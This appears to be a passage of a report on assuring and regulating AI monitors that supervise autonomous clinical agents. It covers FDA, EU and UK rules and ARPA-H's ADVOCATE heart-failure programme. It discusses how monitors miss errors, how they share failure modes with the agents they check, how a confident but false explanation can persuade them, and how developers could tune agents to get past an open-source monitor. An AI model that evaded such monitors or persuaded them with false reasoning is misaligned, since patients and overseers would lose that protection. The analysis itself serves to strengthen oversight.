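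The assessor's job is to look for ways each claim could be false. For example, suppose the agent makes 30 serious errors in 10,000 proposals and the monitor catches 95% of them. The manufacturer argues that the 1.5 errors left on average are acceptable. But if clinicians reject only 80% of the errors that the monitor flags, the monitor and clinicians together stop just 76%, and about seven serious errors reach patients. The requirement was wrong because it relied on an unstated assumption that clinicians would act on every flag, and even a perfect score in the verification test would not have revealed this.

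AMLAS deals with a single learned component, so an assessor should add a claim that the monitor does not tend to miss the errors the agent actually makes. The evidence has to come from testing the monitor and the agent on the same cases. Whoever writes an assurance case also chooses its claims, so even a long and well-documented case can leave out a hazard that nobody thought of. The assessor should therefore write a separate list of hazards before reading the case.

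### When is a monitor a medical device in the United States?

In US law, how a monitor is regulated depends mostly on what the manufacturer intends it to do. A monitor built into the heart-failure agent's product is part of that device, and FDA would review it as one of the agent's risk controls. If a company sold the same monitor separately, to check other companies' agents while they treat patients, the monitor would probably be a device in its own right. FDA might treat it as an *accessory*, a device that supports another device, and would then classify it by its own risks.

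Some software that supports clinicians' decisions is exempt, but the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. A commercial version of the Stanford monitor would therefore probably need FDA's permission. A dashboard that only tracks how a hospital's patients change over time is less likely to count as a device, because it does not influence the treatment of any particular patient.

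FDA could also qualify a monitor as a Medical Device Development Tool, which is a method, material or measurement for assessing the safety, effectiveness or performance of medical devices. A qualified tool has a *context of use*, which defines what it may measure and for what purpose. Manufacturers can use the tool within that context without justifying it again in every application. Qualification is separate from clearance as a device. FDA first cleared Apple's atrial fibrillation history feature as a device for people with the condition, and in 2024 qualified it as a tool for measuring atrial fibrillation in clinical studies.

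Qualification of this kind does not cover software that can stop live care, because measuring errors is a much easier task than preventing them. Take the monitor from the earlier example, which has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95% and flags 770 of 10,000 proposals. If a researcher knows these two rates, the number of errors follows from a standard correction:

errors = (flags − 5% of all proposals) / (0.95 − 0.05) = (770 − 500) / 0.90 = 300

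The answer is exactly right, so the monitor would be excellent for comparing two agents in a trial. Yet 15 of the 300 errors would still have reached patients if it had been the only safeguard, and 485 patients would have waited for prescriptions that were correct. A company that wanted to use a qualified monitor to block doses would need evidence about these harms and, if the device requires one, a marketing authorisation.

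### The FDA discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Generative AI is the technology behind most supervisory agents. The paper is not guidance, and FDA explains on its web page that the paper does not propose policy changes or communicate the agency's expectations for future applications. FDA also leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers.

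*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) sorts the functions of a device by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. The heart-failure agent would rank high on both. Adding a supervisory agent might not lower its rank for independence, because the step below full autonomy is action under the supervision of a health care professional, and a language model is not a health care professional.

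In Question 20 of its discussion paper on generative AI medical devices, FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" can do part of the monitoring after a device is on the market (Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). The law firm Hall Render, in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), adds that FDA recognises that these agents would need evaluation too. FDA's question leaves open how to evaluate them, and it concerns tracking a device over many cases, which is a different task from blocking a dangerous dose.

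The other monitoring methods in the paper are repeating the original benchmark tests, looking for drift, and having independent clinicians review a sample of real cases. Only the clinicians' review can directly find natural errors that both the device and its monitor have missed, and only if the sample is random. If a supervisory agent picked the cases that looked most suspicious, the clinicians would mostly see errors that the agent had already noticed.

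#### Language models as adjudicators

According to the consultancy Innolitics, FDA also wants whoever judges whether a device's outputs were right to be independent of both the company that submits the device and the developer of the underlying model. These expectations "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM" (large language model). Innolitics concludes that FDA would accept an LLM as a judge if it is independent and qualified. Innolitics adds its own sensible condition that people should check the LLM's verdicts on a subset of cases.

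Independence between companies may not be enough, because Kim and colleagues found that language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Suppose the heart-failure agent makes 300 errors and the monitor misses 60 of them, mostly in patients with kidney disease. A language model from a third company then adjudicates the cases and recognises all 240 errors that the monitor caught, but only 20 of the 60 that it missed. The monitor's sensitivity appears to be 92% (240 of 260 errors) when it is actually 80% (240 of 300). An assessor therefore has to compare the adjudicator with human experts on cases that the monitor passed, especially in groups where the monitor and adjudicator might share a weakness.

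Whether an output counts as an error also depends on what it is compared with. For outputs with no single correct answer, FDA suggests using the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. DHInsights notes that it is unclear how comparison with an average clinician would fit with legal liability for harm. Such a comparison could also lower the standard for a monitor. If a median clinician would overlook a drug interaction, an agent that overlooks it has arguably met the standard, and the monitor's flag would not count as a correct detection.

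#### Less evidence before release, more afterwards

The most consequential proposal is in Question 18, where FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before release covers one version of the model and one group of patients, while continuous monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. The consultancy is paid to help companies through FDA review and has promoted the idea since 2024, but its argument is sound within its limits.

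Lenz is more sceptical. FDA has said before that data collected after release can fill gaps in the earlier evidence, but in her experience it has been reluctant to accept this in practice. She also thinks the ideas for monitoring after release may require new legal authority. FDA is already trying something similar on a small scale in a pilot called TEMPO. Participating companies collect real-world data while exempt from the usual authorisation before release, according to MedTech Dive. One participant offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

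The exchange would be bad if the monitoring consisted mainly of a learned monitor. FDA would have less evidence about the device and would rely on a second model to make up for it, and the errors that model missed would go unrecorded. Random checks by clinicians would fix this, but the samples have to be large. In the earlier example, a clinic that checked 3,000 unflagged proposals could claim a sensitivity of only about 90%. A manufacturer that promised to review 50 cases a month would therefore offer very little evidence in return for a lighter application.

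#### Access to foundation models

Manufacturers that build on another company's foundation model often don't know how that company trained it. FDA suggests a voluntary file in which the developer would describe the model, including its architecture, the origin of its training data and its known failures. According to Hall Render, FDA reviewers could use the file without the device manufacturer seeing its contents.

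If the agent and its monitor ran on models from two companies, FDA could compare both companies' files to look for shared training data. A laboratory hired by the manufacturer normally couldn't do this, because it would see neither file. However, submitting a file would be voluntary, and Innolitics quotes FDA's concern that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information.

### What commenters want

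The comment period ended on 19 October 2026. *GenAI*, by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), reports more than 500 comments offering competing advice.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the two-part assessment of risk but does not want it to determine which approval route a device must take. It asks FDA to develop test standards with industry and standards bodies. It wants companies to test specific tasks, such as recognising when to escalate a case, and opposes broader claims that a device is competent. Testing by task would suit monitors well, since they mostly escalate cases. The Chamber also asks FDA to consider the harm from escalating too often as well as too rarely, which for a monitor means reporting both false alarms and missed errors.

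The Chamber wants FDA to judge a patient-facing function by whether adequate safeguards apply before its output influences a clinical decision. This would make monitors more valuable to manufacturers, because adding one could lower a device's assessed risk. The request is reasonable if the safeguards work, but FDA needs to see the monitor's miss rate on that device's errors before lowering the assessed risk.

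Provider groups and the device industry had already disagreed about monitoring. When FDA asked how to track the performance of AI devices in use, it received more than 100 comments. MedTech Dive reports that patients called for stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, and device companies asked FDA to use its existing rules. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a similar split after a 2024 advisory meeting. The industry group AdvaMed considered FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted new approval routes.

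Each group has proposed an arrangement that leaves much of the work to someone else. Hospitals cannot check a model's training data, and manufacturers cannot see what happened to most patients, so neither can do the whole task alone. FDA has asked how to divide it. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), reports that FDA is also considering whether independent third parties could run benchmark tests, maintain the test data or supply the adjudicators. A third party that kept the test cases secret would prevent developers from training on them.

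Binding rules may be far off. The law firm Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), notes that after publishing its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, FDA took two years to release an action plan and longer to issue the main guidance documents. However, FDA Law Blog lists a guidance document on risk assessment and evidence for generative AI devices as "Under Construction".

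Senator Bill Cassidy has released a draft of the PATIENT AI Act, which would let FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*. Comments are due by 1 December 2026. Faster review would bring improved agents to patients sooner, but each update can also change the errors a monitor has to catch, so the monitor would need to be tested on a rolling basis too.

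### ECRI and evidence from hospitals

FDA has also begun to look for evidence from hospitals. In November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, said at a conference that FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). He gave no timetable, contract value or names of hospitals, and ECRI is still looking for hospitals to take part.

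Combining data from several hospitals would make rare errors easier to study. At an error rate of 0.1%, the clinic in the earlier shadow-mode example would need more than three years to encounter 59 errors. Twelve such clinics together would need about 14 weeks, although reviewers would still have to judge roughly 59,000 proposals. But the combined figure could hide a local failure like those in the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, since each clinic would contribute only about five errors.

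ECRI's network for reporting medical device problems now also covers AI. Such reports can quickly reveal a new kind of failure but, like other incident reports, can't provide a miss rate.

Schabacker also questioned how much protection a human reviewer provides. A hospital can require a clinician to look at every X-ray that an AI system has read, but a brief glance does not show how often clinicians catch serious errors. He advised hospitals to audit this check and to settle, before they introduce a device, who has the authority to intervene. Settling that authority is more urgent when the device has a monitor. If the supervisory agent stops the heart-failure agent on a Saturday night, someone has to take over its patients, and someone has to decide when it is safe to restart.

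### Rules in Europe and Britain

The EU's Medical Device Regulation does not mention learned monitors, but several of its requirements apply to them. Manufacturers must verify and validate their software, track its performance after release, and reduce the risks from any single fault as far as possible. Software that influences the use of a device takes that device's risk class. A separately sold monitor for a high-risk dosing agent would therefore be high-risk too, whereas the FDA would classify an accessory by its own risks.

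Most medical software with a diagnostic or therapeutic purpose needs approval from a notified body. The regulation forbids notified bodies from advising the companies whose devices they assess, which protects their technical independence. But they still depend financially on manufacturers, who can choose which one to use.

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems. These include AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of medical devices, if the device needs a notified body's approval. A learned monitor fits the definition of a safety component well, since it fulfils a safety function. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, control the quality of the training data, keep automatic logs and show that the system is accurate and robust. People must be able to oversee the system, interrupt it and guard against trusting it too much. A supervisory agent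 can help them but can't replace them, because the Act requires human oversight.

The Act would also give assessors more access. A notified body can obtain the training and test data where it needs them, and can run its own tests if the manufacturer's are unsatisfactory. If all other reasonable means fail, it can ask for access to the trained model itself. It could then check whether a device and its monitor were trained on the same scans.

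The EU AI Act's high-risk requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The requirements could change again before then. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of them would not apply directly.

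Stricter rules for tracking medical devices after their release took effect in Britain in June 2025. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has also examined monitoring tools in its AI Airlock, a programme where it works with companies on the problems of specific AI products. The first group included FAMOS, the service that monitors hospitals' AI tools for drift. Taking part does not mean that the MHRA has approved a product. A drift monitor like FAMOS also addresses only part of the problem.

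The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), whose members include FDA and the MHRA, tries to align national rules. Its January 2025 principles of good machine learning practice call for test data independent of the training data and for monitoring of models in use. A further draft, N93, followed in April 2026. IMDRF documents have legal force only where a national regulator adopts them, so a manufacturer can't rely on either text to show that its monitor meets the law.

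### Who checks the checker?

One objection to the above is that nobody can fully verify a learned monitor, so it seems to need a monitor of its own, and so on without end.

Adding more learned models does not answer the objection. In the kidney example, 60 of the agent's 300 errors get past the monitor. Suppose a second monitor has the same miss rates, 80% in kidney patients and 5% in everyone else, and fails independently of the first within each group. About 39 errors still get past both monitors, nearly all of them in kidney patients, and false alarms almost double. If the two monitors tend to miss the same kidney patients, the second one helps even less.

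Innolitics has proposed a chain of checks for judging test results. One language model grades the device's outputs, a second checks the first, and engineers and radiologists audit the grades, with a requirement that they accept more than 95%. The human audit is the important part, but the 95% threshold is weak, because a grader that approved every output would meet it if fewer than 5% were wrong. The auditors should set a separate requirement for grades of the outputs they themselves consider wrong.

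The test set must also contain enough errors. Innolitics suggests having people label 1,000 reports instead of 10,000, and training a language model to judge the rest. With an error rate of 3%, 1,000 reports contain about 30 errors. Even if the model recognised all 30 in a fresh set of that size, its true sensitivity could be as low as 90%.

The chain can end at a component that is simple enough to verify. An assessor can test a fixed dosing rule on every possible input, as with the 72,922 combinations in the earlier example. A simple timer can put the agent into its safe state if the monitor has not responded within a minute. Neither needs another monitor to evaluate its decisions, though someone still has to check that it is running. But the timer detects only a monitor that has stopped responding, and the dosing rule catches only doses above its limit, so a wrong verdict can get past both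 if it arrives on time and the dose is within the limit.

For errors of judgement, the chain of checks has to end with specialists, who adjudicate random samples of unflagged cases, and with patient outcomes. These outcomes include later blood tests, which can show a dangerous potassium level without relying on any model's output.

Human reviewers can assess the monitor even though they make mistakes too. In the study by Farrow and colleagues, reviewers agreed on whether an error mattered in only 69% of cases. But reviewers are estimating how often the monitor fails, so occasional mistakes make the estimate less precise or shift it by an amount that a second group of reviewers can measure. It is more important that their mistakes differ from the monitor's, which is likely for a cardiologist who examines the patient and less likely for one who reads only the record that the monitor used.

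Outcomes also arrive only after the harm, which is a serious drawback. If an error is very rare, there may never be enough outcomes to count. At one fatal error in 10,000 proposals, finding 59 of them would take about 590,000 cases, or 32 years at a clinic with 50 proposals a day. If no simple rule can catch such an error either, neither a second monitor nor a better assessor will answer the objection. The remaining option is to take that decision away from the agent and require a clinician's approval every time.

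## How does the ADVOCATE programme put this into practice?

ARPA-H invited proposals for ADVOCATE, its heart-failure programme, in January 2026 and announced six winning teams in September. The programme will cost $62.7 million over four years, and ARPA-H will spend at most $33.7 million of that in the first. Three companies are building competing versions of the patient-facing agent, Stanford University is building the supervisory agent, and two health systems will deploy both kinds of agent.

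| Team | Task | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Atman Health | Patient-facing agent | A language model talks to patients, and a fixed rule engine makes the clinical decisions |
| Tempus AI | Patient-facing agent | An existing patient app gains continuous monitoring, with a deeper analysis when a patient's health changes |
| UpDoc | Patient-facing agent | A language model handles the conversation, and clinician-built rules check each proposed action |
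| Stanford University | Supervisory agent | Three stages of checks, from cheap to expensive |
| Duke University | Deployment | Tests in five health systems and at rural sites |
| Kaiser Permanente | Deployment | Use across 21 medical centres and more than 260 clinics |

Tempus says its award is worth up to $9.5 million. Pennic (2026), in *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI*, reports that UpDoc will receive up to $9.2 million and has Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA as partners.

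The patient-facing agents will read patients' records and data from wearable devices, answer questions, book appointments and change prescriptions. Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the programme, wants them to do "everything a clinician can do over the phone", as quoted in TechTarget's *Inside HHS's AI push*.

The solicitation, ARPA-H's call for proposals, sets out a 39-month timetable. The dates below assume that it started in September 2026.

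| Months | Approximate dates | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 11 | June to August 2027 | First outside evaluation, with synthetic patients |
| 12 | September 2027 | ARPA-H decides which teams continue |
| 21 to 23 | June to August 2028 | Second outside evaluation, with human users |
| 24 | September 2028 | Second selection; applications for the patient-facing agents due at FDA |
| 24 to 39 | Until December 2029 | Randomised studies in the health systems |

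There are no results yet. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* page reported none as of 3 December 2026.

### What the supervisory agent has to do

The supervisory agent receives both the patient's messages and the clinical agent's responses. Suppose a patient writes that she has felt dizzy since yesterday, and her blood pressure cuff shows 88/54. The clinical agent tells her to keep taking her tablets and have a blood test next week. The supervisory agent has to judge four things:

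- *Risk* is the harm that acting, or failing to act, could do. If she stays on the same doses, she may faint and injure herself.
- *Acuity* is how urgently she needs care. With blood pressure this low, someone should speak to her today.
- *Accuracy* is whether the clinical agent's answer is right. Here it is probably wrong, because her tablets may be causing the problem.
- *Uncertainty* is how doubtful the clinical agent's reasoning is. She could also be dehydrated or have an irregular heartbeat, and a text message can't settle which.

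It then lets the answer through or sends it to a clinician. The four judgements can conflict. For example, if the agent tells a patient with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, the answer is accurate, but the clinic still needs to know. The solicitation lets the developer choose how to combine the four judgements into one decision, and that choice will largely determine how many false alarms clinicians receive.

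The hard stop applies to the whole clinical agent, so a false alarm would affect every patient at once. ARPA-H does not define how much worse the agent's reasoning has to get before a stop, or what still works in safe mode. If safe mode shut the agent down completely, a clinic could suddenly have thousands of patients to look after. It would be better to let the agent keep answering calls and passing on urgent symptoms, but block it from changing prescriptions.

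The supervisory agent must also log everything the clinical agents do, follow changes in medical guidelines and send anonymised data to regulators. It must be *disease-agnostic*, so that it can later monitor agents for other conditions. Warraich considers it the harder of the two agents to build, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*. He would also like it to be open source, though ARPA-H does not require this. Open code would let outside assessors examine the monitor, but makers of clinical agents could also use it to tune their products to get past the monitor.

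### Stanford's three stages

ARPA-H describes Stanford's design as a "three-stage, compute-escalating pipeline", which means that cheap checks come first and the most expensive one comes last.

The first stage filters outliers. It might catch a potassium value of 4.2 mistyped as 42, or a patient on dialysis if the clinical agent's training data included few such patients. The second stage applies rules and could block a dose above the maximum or a drug the patient is allergic to. The third is a "deep-research auditing agent", presumably a language model that searches the record and the medical literature. The pipeline gives a reason for its verdict on each claim, so a clinician who receives a flag can see the problem. The Stanford text checker of Chung and colleagues also works claim by claim, but ARPA-H does not say whether the new system builds on it.

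The description doesn't specify which proposals reach the third stage. Suppose the first two stages flag 1,000 of 10,000 proposals, including 120 of the agent's 300 errors, and the auditing agent recognises 95% of the errors it receives. If only the flagged proposals go to the auditing agent, the pipeline catches 114 errors, or 38%. If every proposal does, it catches 285, but the third stage takes ten times as much computing. As a compromise, Stanford could send the auditing agent every proposal that might do serious harm and a random sample of the rest. Stanford could also use the sample to estimate how many errors the first two stages miss.

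Response time could also limit the third stage. ARPA-H wants the supervisory agent to respond within three seconds at first and within one second later, and a thorough search may take longer. A prescription change can wait a few minutes for the result, but the third stage might have to check some telephone conversations with patients after they have ended, when it is too late to stop bad advice.

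The rules in the second stage may add little for Atman Health's agent. The company says the agent's engine already contains more than 9,000 clinical criteria and 6,900 schedules for adjusting doses. If Stanford writes its rules from the same guidelines, both sets will approve most of the same doses. Stanford's rules would still catch programming mistakes in Atman's engine, but many of the agent's remaining errors are likely to start with the language model, for example when it misreads a patient's record and gives the engine the wrong facts.

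ARPA-H's announcement includes no figures on how well any stage works. *Project seeks to create oversight for AI use in healthcare* (Vuong, 2026) reports on a Stanford project called STEWARD, which may be the same work.

### How separate are the agents?

In its solicitation, ARPA-H calls it "essential" to develop and train the supervisory agent's model independently of the clinical agent, to prevent overfitting and minimise "AI sycophancy". An overfitted monitor would be tuned to one clinical agent's behaviour and might fail with another. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with what it is told, so a sycophantic monitor would approve a proposal because the clinical agent stated it confidently.

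ARPA-H has kept the developers of the two kinds of agent fairly separate. An organisation could apply to build both only by submitting separate, technically independent proposals, and ARPA-H chose different organisations for each. Health systems that applied to deploy the agents could not join a team that builds them. However, ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* allow individual clinicians from those health systems to consult for the development teams if they disclose any conflict of interest.

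The solicitation also requires the two kinds of team to pool data and resources and to merge their agents into one product. Some of this is unavoidable, because the supervisory agent can't stop an agent it isn't connected to, and Stanford needs to study the clinical agents' real errors. But several shared causes of failure remain. The failures in the last column are illustrations.

| Shared element | Arrangement in ADVOCATE | How both agents could fail |
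|---|---|---|
| Patient records | Both learn from records of the same health systems | The records rarely mention over-the-counter painkillers, which can worsen heart failure, so neither agent asks about them |
| Human feedback | Clinicians in those health systems correct both | Clinicians who hesitate to give full doses to patients over 80 teach both agents to hesitate |
| Foundation model | Developers must build on existing models | Both agents run on the same company's model and misread the same abbreviation |
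| Safety benchmarks | The teams develop them together | A hazard missing from the benchmarks gets little attention from either team |
| Reasoning | The supervisory agent follows the clinical agent's reasoning as it works | A confident but false explanation persuades the monitor |

Separate training does not remove the danger in the last row, because the monitor still reads the explanation. Stanford could have the monitor judge the patient's data and the proposal before it reads the explanation, and again afterwards. A change of verdict would be a reason to involve a clinician.

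ARPA-H could reduce the sharing of records and feedback by reserving one health system for the supervisory agent. For example, the clinical agents could learn only from Duke's patients and clinicians, while Stanford trains its monitor at Kaiser Permanente. The supervisory agent's broader purpose already reduces the sharing a little, because ARPA-H expects the agent to benefit from records of patients with other diseases.

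The foundation models are harder to assess. OpenAI is one of UpDoc's partners, and ARPA-H's announcement does not name the model behind Stanford's system. Choosing another company's model would help only slightly, because language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The evaluator should therefore find out which models both agents use and test for shared errors whether or not the models are the same.

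### The two outside evaluations

The evaluator is the Johns Hopkins laboratory, which works for ARPA-H, not the developers. ARPA-H has an interest in the programme's success, but it also has a reason to find out early which agents don't work.

The laboratory will help ARPA-H and the health systems develop the measures of success. Involving the health systems is sensible because hospitals know which errors do the most damage. But according to ARPA-H's announcement, the development teams will also work together on evaluation protocols, so the companies being tested will help design the test. It is reasonable for them to know what the laboratory will measure, as long as they never see the test cases.

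In the first evaluation, the agents will treat synthetic patients. The laboratory can give these patients any hazard, and it knows the right answer in each case. It also has to test the agents' limits with unusual cases. But if a language model writes the synthetic records, they may be tidier than real ones, with fewer contradictory notes and missing results, so both agents could do well on them and then struggle in a real clinic.

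The second evaluation will compare the clinical agents with cardiologists, using human users. The solicitation is inconsistent about these users, mentioning actual or simulated patients in one passage but only simulated ones in the table of targets. If the users are playing patients, nobody takes the drugs the agent prescribes, so the study can't show what happens after an error gets past the monitor.

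The randomised studies at the end should provide that evidence. They will compare patients who have the agents with patients in usual care, counting hospital admissions, emergency visits, deaths from heart disease and other serious events. For good ethical reasons, the plan doesn't include a group treated by a clinical agent without a supervisory agent, so a good outcome would not show how much the supervisory agent contributed. The clinical agent may simply have made few errors.

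These studies could hide the supervisory agent's failures, because ARPA-H asks the health systems to explain how they will assess errors and measure the clinical agent's effectiveness "via the Supervisory Agent". If the supervisory agent missed an error, the count of the clinical agent's errors would omit it too, and both agents would look better than they are. Kaiser Permanente also plans to run the agents in shadow mode, and its clinicians could use that period to review a random sample of unflagged proposals.

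ARPA-H's choice of teams also weakens its control over the supervisory agent. It can drop one of the three clinical agents after an evaluation and still have two. Only one team is building a supervisory agent, so if the result were disappointing, ARPA-H would have to accept it, delay the programme or start again.

### What the targets leave undefined

The solicitation sets numerical targets for each evaluation, and ARPA-H will use the results to decide who continues. The last row gives the limit on the clinical agent's own errors.

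| Measure | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the clinical agent's accuracy | Above 85% | Above 95% |
| Recognising high-quality treatment recommendations | Above 85% | Above 95% |
| Quantifying the rate of hallucinations (invented facts) | Above 85% | Above 95% |
| Determining the uncertainty of a clinical inference | Above 85% | Above 95% |
| Determining acuity and the risk of an intervention | Above 90% | Above 97% |
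| Judging whether the right member of staff received a task | Above 90% | Above 97% |
| Clinical agent's serious error rate | Below 5% | Below 3% |

These targets come from the January 2026 version of the solicitation, which ARPA-H amended twice in February. The official text is on SAM.gov, the US government's contracting website. BidPulsar's copy of the notice, *Agentic AI-EnableD CardioVascular CAre TransfOrmation (ADVOCATE) Innovative Solutions Opening (ISO)*, lists the sections that changed. The section with the targets is not on the list, so they probably still apply. But the second amendment narrowed the clinical agent's task to heart failure, dropping patients who had only had a heart attack, as Apadula explains in *ARPA-H’s ADVOCATE Program*.

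None of the targets specifies what the percentage measures. If "accuracy" means the share of all verdicts that are right, a monitor that approves everything would pass both evaluations. If the clinical agent were just inside its error limits, the monitor's verdicts on serious errors would be right 95% of the time in the first evaluation and 97% in the second. If the target means sensitivity, a monitor that flags everything would pass. ARPA-H needs to set separate limits for missed errors and false alarms.

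The target for hallucinations is also ambiguous because it could apply to the overall rate or to individual messages. Suppose the clinical agent invents a fact in 400 of 10,000 messages. If the supervisory agent flags 400 messages and half are the wrong ones, it would report the correct rate but miss 200 invented facts. That would be accurate enough for a monthly report, but it would not be enough to protect patients.

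The limit on serious errors is the most important gap, because the solicitation doesn't define a serious error or say what the 3% is a share of. Take a health system with 10,000 heart failure patients and one proposed action per patient per week, which makes 520,000 actions a year:

| Meaning of 3% | Serious errors a year | Missed at 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of actions | 15,600 | 780 |
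| 3% of patients have one serious error in a year | 300 | 15 |

On the first reading, the average patient would face about one and a half serious errors a year before the monitor intervened, and the monitor would miss about one for every 13 patients. On the second, it would miss one for every 670 patients. An agent could meet the target on either reading, but few clinicians would want an agent that met it only on the first.

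The solicitation also sets no minimum number of errors for testing the monitor, and each evaluation must finish within two months. At an error rate of 3%, the 59-error test requires about 1,970 actions. The three clinical agents are likely to make different kinds of error, so the laboratory would have to test the monitor with each. If all three reached the second evaluation, reviewers would need to judge about 5,900 actions in two months, or nearly 100 a day.

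### Ending clinicians' approval of every output

The main purpose of the supervisory agent, in ARPA-H's words, is to "get past the current paradigm" in which clinicians approve an AI system's outputs before anyone acts on them. ARPA-H tells applicants that "more automation is preferred" for both kinds of agent, and the second amendment made a high degree of automation a primary criterion in choosing the winners. Applicants building the supervisory agent therefore have an awkward incentive to send fewer cases to clinicians, because that is the easiest way to make the agent look more automated.

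ARPA-H's case rests on the shortage of specialists. Nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist, and ARPA-H argues that many deaths from heart disease are preventable with affordable drugs, diet and exercise. If a clinician has to approve every step, the number of clinicians still limits how many patients an agent can treat.

In the example of 10,000 patients, if each review takes five minutes, approving all 520,000 actions would take about 43,000 hours a year, the work of some 25 full-time clinicians. If 3% of actions are serious errors and the monitor has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, it would flag about 40,000 actions, including 25,000 false alarms, and two clinicians could review them all.

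The effect on safety is less clear. If clinicians reviewed every action and caught 90% of the 15,600 serious errors, 1,560 would reach patients. If they reviewed only the flagged actions and still caught 90% of the errors among them, about 2,260 would reach patients: 780 that the monitor missed and 1,480 that the clinicians approved. To match full review, they would need to catch about 95% of the flagged errors. They might manage this, since they would have far fewer cases to review and a reason to suspect each one. Clinicians reviewing a long queue of mostly correct proposals may also catch fewer than 90% of the errors. If they caught only 80%, 3,120 would reach patients, and using the monitor would be safer.

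ARPA-H could measure the effect of replacing full review in the second evaluation, which will already involve cardiologists. One group of cardiologists could review every proposal from the clinical agents, and another could review only those that the supervisory agent flagged. Without such a comparison, nobody will know whether the change makes care safer or more dangerous.

The most direct objection comes from the American Medical Association, whose chief executive, John Whyte, supports better access to treatment but told reporters that autonomous heart care "without clear physician oversight raises serious concerns about patient safety". Fierce Healthcare also quotes the American Heart Association, which supports the programme but does not see AI as a replacement for cardiologists. TechTarget's *ARPA-H selects 6 teams for agentic cardiovascular AI program* likewise contrasts the programme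 with experts' emphasis on human oversight.

Whyte's objection is strongest for patients who already have a cardiologist, because they have the most to lose from a worse check. For a patient who would otherwise wait months for a dose increase, even an imperfect agent may be an improvement. But these patients live where it is hardest to refer a flagged case to a clinician. A supervisory agent that escalates a dangerous potassium level in a county without a cardiologist protects the patient only if a clinician elsewhere is on duty and can change the prescription.

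ARPA-H's solicitation asks the health systems to set limits on the agents' autonomy and to require a clinician's approval in high-risk situations. A health system could begin by requiring approval for every prescription change, then lift the requirement for one type of change at a time. It might start with small dose increases for patients with healthy kidneys, once reviewers had checked enough unflagged cases of that type. Spironolactone for patients with advanced kidney disease might always need approval.
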